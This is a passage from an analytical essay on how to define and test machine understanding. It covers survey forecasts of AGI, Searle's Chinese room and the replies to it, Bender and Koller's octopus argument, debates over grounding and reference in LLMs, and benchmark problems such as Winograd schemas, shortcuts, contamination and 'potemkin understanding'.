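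### Forecasts that depend on the milestone

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases, which counts against Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the second date is later because full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. The questions differed mainly in that one concerned tasks and the other occupations. An occupation is arguably just a large task, or a set of them, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view that a precise question could reveal.

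These forecasts also change quickly. A survey a year earlier had put the two milestones at 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues add that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even if the definition stays the same.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, in 2047. Excluding physical work makes this milestone easier to reach than full automation, but requiring 90th-percentile performance makes it harder. Wording can't explain the whole difference between 2050 and 2116, because assuming a date by 2100 also excludes the latest possible dates, and the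 forecasters were different people answering three years later.

"Every" is also much stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's charter, so someone could, without contradiction, expect AGI in OpenAI's sense in 2030 and the institute's milestone in 2050. But differences in definition don't explain all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

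### What economic value measures

Success at paid work is good evidence of ability because clients reject work that doesn't meet their needs, and most jobs combine skills that short tests examine separately. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without special preparation for those tasks, would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills. Their argument seems right for a single system that can also learn new jobs, but it is much less convincing for a large collection of specialised programs.

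Economic value is nevertheless a poor definition of intelligence. A teacher doesn't become less intelligent when she retires, and caring for a relative takes the same skill whether or not anyone pays for it. Prices also depend on things other than a machine's ability. If a law required a human signature on every audit, an AI accountant would lose much of its market value without losing any ability.

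Economic definitions measure how far machines could replace people at work, which is worth tracking for its own sake. A government planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs machines can do, at what cost and with how much checking. It has little reason to care whether one general system or a thousand narrow ones do the work. Someone interested in intelligence, however, learns more from how GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery than from the price of the task.

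## Strong AI: whether running a program could amount to understanding

Strong AI, in Searle's sense, is the thesis that running the right program would be enough for a machine to understand. By "understand", Searle meant grasping what words mean, which is more than producing the right words at the right time. For example, a machine could keep a company's accounts without mistakes, and people could still wonder whether it knows what money is.

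### The Chinese room

Searle tested the thesis by imagining that he was the computer. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. They call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he passes back answers, and the rules a program. Searle knows none of this. The rules are so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers look just like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that the story is about a man and a hamburger.

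The people outside also pass him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. He answers the English questions because he knows what the words mean, and the Chinese ones by comparing shapes. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since he runs the Chinese program and understands no Chinese. He allows that such a program might explain part of how people understand stories, but says that nobody has given the slightest reason to think so.

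The idea of people running programs by hand predates Searle's Chinese room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Turing's "paper machine" of 1948, a set of written instructions for chess that someone could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

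### What the conclusion denies

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in premises:

1. Programs are formal. They specify how to manipulate symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, no program is enough by itself for a mind.

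Philosophers usually call the form "syntax" and the content "semantics". The Chinese room is there to support the third premise.

Searle's conclusion doesn't limit what a machine can do, because he stipulates that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. It also doesn't rule out a thinking machine made of silicon, and Searle accepts that a brain is a computer under some description. His argument answers only the question of whether the mind is a program, which he separates in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* from whether a computer could simulate the brain.

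Searle then adds that brains cause minds. He infers that any other system that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's, much as an electric engine must be at least as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The system could work by a different mechanism, but Searle doesn't specify which of the brain's powers matter.

The Chinese room argument doesn't show that any particular computer lacks understanding. If the man runs the program without understanding Chinese, then running the program isn't sufficient for understanding, but another system running it might understand for some further reason. In 1980 Searle went further and said that Schank's computer had nothing the man in the room lacked, although its hardware was different. By 1990 he accepted that logic alone doesn't rule out a computer giving off consciousness as it gives off heat, though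 he considered the idea scientifically out of the question. The Chinese room provides no evidence for that judgement, which is about hardware.

### Whether something else in the room understands

The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules, notes and symbols. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

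This answer assumes that Searle must understand whatever a system inside him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Copeland disputes this, because parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, yet most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves. The philosopher David Cole adds that the Chinese answers wouldn't be Searle's. Asked in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, Searle would hand out replies about someone else. Cole and others conclude that the running program might create a separate mind, much as a games console creates characters that are distinct from the console. This is known as the virtual mind reply.

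A separate biography doesn't prove that there is a separate mind. A novelist can invent a detailed life for a character without creating a person who lived it. Searle similarly objects that his critics' only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that it passes the Turing test, whose adequacy is part of the dispute. He adds that his stomach also processes information under some description, so the systems reply may imply that it understands too. This comparison goes too far because a stomach can't answer questions about a story, but Searle would reply that the Chinese symbols are answers only to the people outside the room.

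The systems reply therefore shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "the man doesn't understand", but it doesn't establish that the system understands. The third premise remains neither proved nor refuted.

### Bodies and simulated brains

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know this, and propose giving it a body with cameras, arms and legs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this and follows the rules as before, so the body has only given him more symbols.

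The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man with a rule book may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. It doesn't follow that every link is wrong, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right one was. Searle has a stronger argument that the robot reply gives up strong AI. If a program produces understanding in a robot but not in a sealed room, the program isn't enough by itself. A researcher who wants to build a machine that understands can accept this, since she doesn't need the program alone to produce the understanding.

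Another proposal is a program that reproduces every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines running it on water pipes, with a man opening and closing valves that correspond to the connections between neurons. The system produces the right answers, but he thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thought. In 1990 he compared this to simulating a stomach, which won't digest a pizza.

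Searle's comparison with a simulated stomach, which cannot digest a pizza, is a good one if understanding depends on particular physical processes, as digestion does. A simulated chess player, however, can win a real game by post, because a move is the same whether a person or a machine chose it. Searle could reply that the machine is playing chess only because people interpret its output that way. Which comparison fits better depends on what understanding is, so the pizza example illustrates Searle's view without supporting it.

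Gradual replacement is a harder case for Searle. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons one at a time with artificial ones that send the same signals. The patient behaves exactly as before, even after the last replacement. Searle's view seems to imply, as the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out, that the patient would keep talking normally but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Understanding would either disappear when one particular neuron was replaced or fade without the patient ever reporting a change. That is hard to believe, although it isn't contradictory. Someone who rejects it has a reason to think that a brain's organisation matters more than its material, and so to doubt the intuition about the pipes.

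### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but objected that his third premise is so close to his conclusion that it assumes what he needs to prove. They illustrated the problem with a parallel argument: electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves aren't enough for luminance, so electricity and magnetism aren't enough for light.

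The Churchlands compare the Chinese room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. James Clerk Maxwell was right that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the man is producing such waves. The room stays pitch-black because he is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see the result. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that Maxwell was wrong. The Churchlands think the Chinese room likewise exploits our ignorance of how meaning arises.

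The slowness of Searle's Chinese room makes it hard to imagine. LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, which would take a man in the room about 26,000 years at one operation a second. Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that reacts too slowly to its surroundings won't survive. But the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that Searle's claim is about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than us, that wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages. The calculation gives us a reason to distrust our intuitions about the room, but it isn't evidence that a fast computer understands.

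Searle answers that physicists can explain light in terms of causes, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers except to trigger the next step of a program. The man could also read his symbols as chess moves, and someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions, because nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct. If his critics appeal instead to the physics of a real computer, they abandon strong AI, which holds that it doesn't matter what the computer is made of.

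Strong AI can be read as the thesis that the right causal organisation is enough for a mind. A program that isn't running causes nothing, but a running program determines which physical states lead to which others, whether in silicon or in water pipes. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies Searle's reasoning with a recipe: recipes are formal, form isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody is only partly fair, since a recipe also specifies ingredients, and the wrong ones won't make a cake, while supporters of strong AI think the ingredients of a mind don't matter. Still, the fact that symbols on paper are inert doesn't refute the thesis. Searle's main argument against it is the example of a program run on water pipes, which relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand.

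Churchland and Churchland also thought that the argument does not apply to neural networks, because networks transform patterns of activity instead of following rules for symbols. Searle replied by imagining a "Chinese gym" in which each person does the job of one part of a network. The Churchlands calculated that imitating a whole brain would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths, and noted that no single neuron understands English either. But Searle is right that a network can run on an ordinary digital computer, as LLMs do, so whatever his argument establishes about programs also applies to LLMs.

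### The octopus and the parrot

A more recent argument is about what LLMs learn from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, that pairs each expression e with the communicative intents i it can evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. An intent is usually about something outside language, as "Open the window!" is about a window.

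In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can still pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to respond that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail to help.

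They tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

This argument differs substantially from Searle's. Searle says that no program is enough by itself for understanding, whatever data the machine has learned from. Bender and Koller object only to training on form alone, and accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction. For Searle, pictures would only be more symbols. Searle also assumes that his machine behaves perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Evidence about what models can do is therefore relevant only to Bender and Koller's argument.

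Much of that evidence seems to count against the prediction. Models that prove theorems and complete freelance projects have gone far beyond stock replies. Bender and Koller can answer that developers no longer train these models only on form. They had also considered a model that learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub and then has to run one. They conceded that this code includes tests that list inputs with their correct outputs, and they counted those tests as partial grounding, meaning a connection between the symbols and what they stand for. But ordinary text is full of similar material, such as repair manuals, laboratory reports and complaints about recipes that didn't work. If all of this counts as grounding, few large collections of text are pure form.

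Translation raises another difficulty for their argument. They wrote that a system trained on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion if it learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they can respond to success at a task in this way, it can no longer count as evidence against their prediction, which becomes true by definition.

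Bender and colleagues gave this view its best-known name in 2021, when they called LLMs "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that, according to the phrase, LLMs can produce fluent text by recombining linguistic forms without any connection to meaning. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that models only repeat stored sentences, but it is a fair warning that fluency doesn't prove understanding.

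### Meaning from the relations between words

One reply to Bender and Koller is that words get much of their meaning from each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this "conceptual role" view to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, and people learn these concepts largely through their connections with other concepts. Text contains many such connections.

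Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that the same pattern of relations can fit many subjects. The meaning of "and" may consist of two rules, one for inferring "A and B" from A and B separately, and one for inferring either part from "A and B". An electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, but it doesn't state anything. They also imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same parameters as one trained on ours.

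If "bat" meant a teapot in English\*, it would be quite a coincidence for its texts to be identical to English ones. Its speakers would presumably write about filling bats and pouring from them, which would change the statistics of the text, unless they held very odd beliefs or lived in a very odd world. The example shows that relations between words don't guarantee one interpretation, but in practice those relations still carry a lot of information about the world.

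In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the underlying puzzle as the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more symbols. A model's training text is much richer than a dictionary, but Harnad's point still applies to simple perceptual words. Text might convey that crimson is closer to scarlet than to green without conveying what any of these colours looks like.

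Current models also learn from images, the results of their actions and human feedback, so Bender and Koller's objection about missing data, as they stated it, no longer covers them. Searle's answer to the robot reply still applies, because the images reach the program as numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also object, because they think that even models trained with human feedback only learn to predict tokens.

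### Whether a model can inherit reference

People can also talk about things they have never encountered. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This becomes her only belief about him, and it is false, because the proof is Kurt Gödel's. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is still referring to Peano, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that an LLM can refer to things in the same way, because its training data consist of words that people have already used to refer to them.

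Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he wouldn't be referring to the emperor. Intentions also settle what ambiguous words mean, such as whether Sita means the animal or the sports equipment when she says that a bat is stuck in the window. In their view, LLMs have no such intentions, so the sentences they produce are literally meaningless, like English words that an ant happens to trace in the sand. Readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and they can still learn from it.

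Part of their case rests on a doubtful description of how LLMs work. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the first step, after which the model repeatedly adjusts those numbers to fit the surrounding words. Rhee emphasises this processing of context, and notes that models can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Such a difference inside the model may or may not amount to an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen think any intention Lucy needs must be very slight, because many speakers couldn't describe one, and they see no clear argument that an LLM can't have it.

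The comparison with an ant is also strained. An ant's trail resembles English by accident, whereas a model produces English because it was trained on text people wrote. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare LLMs to a photocopier, whose copies of a book are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves the author's text. The objection is fair, since an LLM can produce sentences that nobody has written, and no author's intention determines what those sentences mean.

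Other philosophers ask what kind of connection with the world a model would need. Rhee reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. They consider referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it represents, the most important. They think the state must carry information about the thing through some causal route, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They don't think this requires a body or direct perception. By this standard, a model that developers reward for correct answers seems a better candidate than one that only predicts text, because being right about the world then helps determine which internal states training preserves.

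Rhee accepts only a "derivative" form of reference in LLMs, inherited from human practice and stored as numerical relations. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a stricter view, arguing that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital. But most people also learned this fact from others, so an objection to second-hand learning alone would apply to much of human knowledge. The objection has to be that a model has no first-hand experience with which to interpret what it learns second-hand.

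Specialists disagree on this question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Even if a program's words inherit their reference from human use, that would show little about whether the program understands them. Lucy refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so reference requires little knowledge. And if reference depends on history, a copy of a program that refers might not refer itself. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, created by lightning in a swamp, would lack beliefs because it had the wrong past. A program assembled by a similar accident would also lack the right history. People who defend LLMs by appealing to their history or their causal links with the world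 therefore agree with Searle that a program isn't enough by itself, but disagree with him about whether the machines running these programs have anything more. Of the theories considered here, only those that locate meaning entirely in a system's internal organisation are compatible with strong AI.

### Other minds and the limits of behavioural tests

The problem of other minds is how we know that other people have thoughts, since we can't observe them directly. A natural answer is that other people behave as we do, and some of Searle's critics argued that we should also attribute thoughts to a computer that behaves the same way. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't explain how we know that anyone else understands.

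Searle says we attribute mental states to dogs and apes because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He would also attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a person, until he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what we should then conclude about intelligent aliens with a completely different biology. Scanning their brains wouldn't help unless we knew which causal powers to look for.

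Asking a machine whether it understands doesn't help answer the question. In 2024 ChatGPT generated a claim that it understood English words, then a concession that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have written both kinds of statement many times, so a model trained on their text could produce either without any insight into itself.

The form of the strong AI thesis creates a further obstacle for behavioural tests. The thesis requires that some program would give understanding to every system that ran it. A computer that passes a test might understand because of its training history, sensors or hardware rather than its program, or it might not understand at all, like the man in the room. If it fails, a different program might succeed. To confirm the thesis, testers would have to show that water pipes running the same program also understand,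 but the pipes would give the same answers whether they understood or not.

A test of behaviour can't detect a difference that, by stipulation, never affects behaviour. This limit isn't a fault in the tests, and it doesn't make strong AI meaningless. Strong AI is a thesis about what understanding consists of, and claims of that kind usually need a theory as well as observations. Physicists could say that a slowly waved magnet produces a kind of invisible light only because they had a theory that explained visible light. No comparable theory of understanding exists, so both sides may be too confident. Searle hasn't identified the causal powers that matter, and his opponents haven't identified the organisation that would be enough.

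The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if no test can reveal "real" understanding, such understanding is causally inert and irrelevant, but that doesn't quite follow. Understanding might cause a person's answers even if something else causes the same answers in a machine, just as petrol moves a petrol car even though an electric motor can move a car equally fast.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes work by Mallory, who draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to deny that meaning is an inner thing or that understanding explains how well people use language. Mallory still doesn't credit LLMs with human-like understanding, so rejecting these ideas doesn't by itself show that machines understand.

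Searle's later work ties understanding to consciousness, which makes the question even harder. When a toddler or a dog responds correctly to a few words, people usually say it understands them without first settling what it experiences. They can judge in the same way whether a model can explain a contract, notice a contradiction or use an unfamiliar word correctly, because these abilities affect behaviour.

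## Understanding as something to be measured

Philosophers who study knowledge often describe understanding in terms of abilities, which researchers can test for in both people and machines. Searle would object that a machine could have all of these abilities and still understand nothing. A more practical problem for testers is that a right answer rarely shows how the person or machine arrived at it.

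### Knowing that and understanding why

Someone who reads that a bridge collapsed because a bolt had rusted can repeat the explanation without understanding it. Philosophers largely agree that this person cannot reason with the explanation. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* lists several abilities that go with understanding. A person who understands the collapse can follow someone else's account of it, explain it in her own words, infer from the state of the bolt that the bridge was in danger, and reach the right conclusion about a similar bridge with a slightly different fault. Smith's *Explanation, understanding, and control* (2014) also requires that she can form rational intentions from the explanation in a range of conceivable conditions. A bridge inspector should be able to use it to decide which bridges to check next.

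In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) find broad agreement among philosophers that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. The most important connections often concern causes or general principles. Someone who grasps them can cope with new situations and answer "what if" questions, such as whether a collapsed bridge would have stood if a particular bolt had been painted. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, since one person can answer more of these questions than another.

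Philosophers disagree about whether understanding why something happened is more than knowing its cause. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that it is. In Morita's view, judging knowledge requires examining how someone came to believe something, whereas judging understanding requires examining what they have achieved. If Morita is right, the unusual way a language model learns doesn't by itself rule out that it understands.

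### Why right answers don't identify a rule

Most teachers would conclude that a pupil who sees 1, 2, 4, 8 and writes 16 is doubling, but another rule gives the same five numbers. If every pair of points on the edge of a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give at most 31 regions, whereas doubling gives 32.

Many other rules fit too. Doubling makes the nth number 2^(n−1). For any number c, this rule gives the same first five answers:

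2^(n−1) + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5)

One of the brackets is zero whenever n is between 1 and 5, so the added part disappears. With c equal to 1, the sixth number is 32 + 120 = 152. A sixth question would reveal the difference, but adding the bracket (n−6) creates a new family of rules that also give the right sixth answer. So no finite number of right answers can identify the rule. Asking the pupil to state the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because she might say "doubling" and still apply it wrongly to large numbers.

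Teachers manage anyway because they know a lot about pupils. Few pupils would think of the circle, and none would secretly add a multiple of 120. The teacher's conclusion depends on both the answers and a belief about which rules a pupil might follow. People have far less experience of how machines go wrong, so the same answers support a weaker conclusion about a machine.

Testing can still be useful. A question about the sixth number can distinguish doubling from counting regions, which a hundred more questions about the first five could not do. A good test of understanding includes questions to which the plausible rules give different answers, so its designers have to think of those rules in advance.

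### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he considered harder to cheat on than Turing's. Each question contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Readers hardly notice the ambiguity, apparently because they know that an object must be smaller than its container. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published an example in 1972.

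Levesque's rules exclude sentence pairs that a program could solve with cruder knowledge. A pair is excluded if one sentence says that some women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. A pair in which a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it" is going fast is also excluded, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Testers also use only one sentence from each pair and choose it at random. A program that always picked the nearer noun would be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so on average it would do no better than guessing.

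People scored 92% on a large sample of the original Winograd schemas. The best of six programs scored 58% on similar questions at the only public contest, in 2016. A language model reached 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues were not convinced that these systems had common sense. They had good reason to know the test's weaknesses, since Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped to create it and Vid Kocijan had led the work on the system that scored 72.5%. In their view, the creators had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine must do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow task and make no progress on the general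 problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues also report that models which resolved a pronoun correctly often couldn't pick out the correct explanation.

It is easy to find fault with a test after a machine has passed it, so one should ask critics what would have convinced them. They suggest having a system read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Leading models now do both. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, completed 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index from clients' written instructions and files.

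SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions covering space and time, social situations and tricks of wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%, a difference of about four questions. The project has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that the best models are no longer far behind ordinary people on short written puzzles of this kind.

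### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in a test but is unreliable elsewhere. Shortcuts are hard to remove. WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 questions in the style of Winograd schemas, filtered by an algorithm to remove questions with such cues. Kocijan and colleagues found that it still included a question in which a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the solver has to say which of them had terrible nerves. A program could answer just because "nerves" and "anxiety" often appear together. One system scored 91.2% on WinoGrande, although Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common sense.

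It isn't always easy to tell a shortcut from knowledge, however. Knowing that anxious people have bad nerves is part of knowing what anxiety is. The association becomes a shortcut if the program relies on it even when the rest of the story contradicts it, for instance if the doctor has already cured Robert. A tester would have to ask about a case like that too.

Scoring each sentence separately can also hide shortcuts. A program that ignores the difference between the two sentences in a Winograd schema gets half of all sentences right but never gets both sentences in a pair right. If testers gave credit only for complete pairs, this program would score zero. A program that got 90% of the sentences right could score from 80% to 90% under that rule, depending on how many of its mistakes fell in the same pairs.

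Another problem is leaked answers, which researchers call contamination. The original schemas are on the web, and a popular set of training questions overlapped heavily with the standard test. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring, training and questions to correct for such flaws, existing models performed significantly worse. They studied models specially trained on this kind of question, so their result doesn't show how a current general-purpose model would do.

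Leaked test questions weaken the evidence that a model understands, but they aren't evidence that it doesn't, so the sensible response is to set a new test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test involving software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memorised answers could account for some of the drop. But the testers made the new version because the old one no longer separated good systems from better ones, so the new questions may also be harder.

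### Stating a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil could recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out what justifies that assumption. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function, f, that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. For the concept of a haiku, f labels poems. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that a person might have, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, for which the following holds:

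if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly has the right interpretation. A keystone can be small because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. For example, a pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will repeat that mistake in haiku after haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

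The number sequence works the same way. If pupils who see 1, 2, 4 either double each number or add 1, then 2, then 3, their next number will be 8 or 7, which shows which rule they are using. This answer is not a keystone if a pupil might instead be counting the regions formed by joining points on a circle, since that also gives 8.

A machine may interpret a concept in a way that no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake façades of Potemkin villages. They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for LLMs if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary, since it would be enough for every misunderstanding LLMs have to be one that people also have.

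The argument doesn't depend on any experimental result, and it affects how to interpret failure. If a person can't say whether two words rhyme, she probably doesn't know what a rhyme is. A language model receives text as tokens rather than sounds, so it might fail the same question for a reason that has little to do with the concept. Anyone who rejects a model's good exam results because its errors are unlike a person's should be equally careful about interpreting its mistakes as if a person had made them.

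To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate their own, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly.

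A separate test measured incoherence by having a model generate an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later say which it was. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates on this test and on classification, so that a score of 1 means no better than guessing.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
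| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| All models tested | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misjudged about 27% of the examples, which is still a lot for systems that had just given a correct definition. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme where the scheme required one, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

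The measures don't agree on which model understands best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at generating and editing examples but nearly the worst at recognising what it had generated. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was much more coherent than DeepSeek-V3 but worse at editing. If all four columns measured understanding, they would probably agree more closely. They may partly measure other things, such as skill at writing verse or care in checking an answer.

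The lack of a human comparison group is a more serious weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would do better, and support this with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. The GPT-4o case is convincing, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that it is odd to expect models to solve problems most people couldn't reason through without mistakes.

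Mancoridis and colleagues also used a method that doesn't need human markers. When a model answered a question correctly, they had it generate related questions, answer them, and mark the answers. They count any disagreement between the answer and the mark as a misunderstanding, and report a rate of 0.62 on the doubled scale, which means disagreement in nearly a third of cases. In their example, Claude correctly stated that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. But people who know what a cousin is also lose count when working out cousins, so a single disagreement doesn't show whether the model slipped or misunderstood the concept, although slips that frequent would also be a serious weakness.

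All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published retest on the leading models of late 2026. It would be a mistake to quote these rates as facts about current systems. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models that give recommendations notice false assumptions in a request, found a related gap. Seven models produced 31,172 answers with visible reasoning. When the reasoning identified the false assumption, the final answer omitted it 27% of the time (6,625 cases).

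A model may understand something without mentioning it, just as a shop assistant may notice that a customer is confused and politely say nothing. But by Smith's standard, someone who understands a problem should be able to act on it, and noticing a mistake doesn't help the customer if the model still gives a bad recommendation.

### The same question many times

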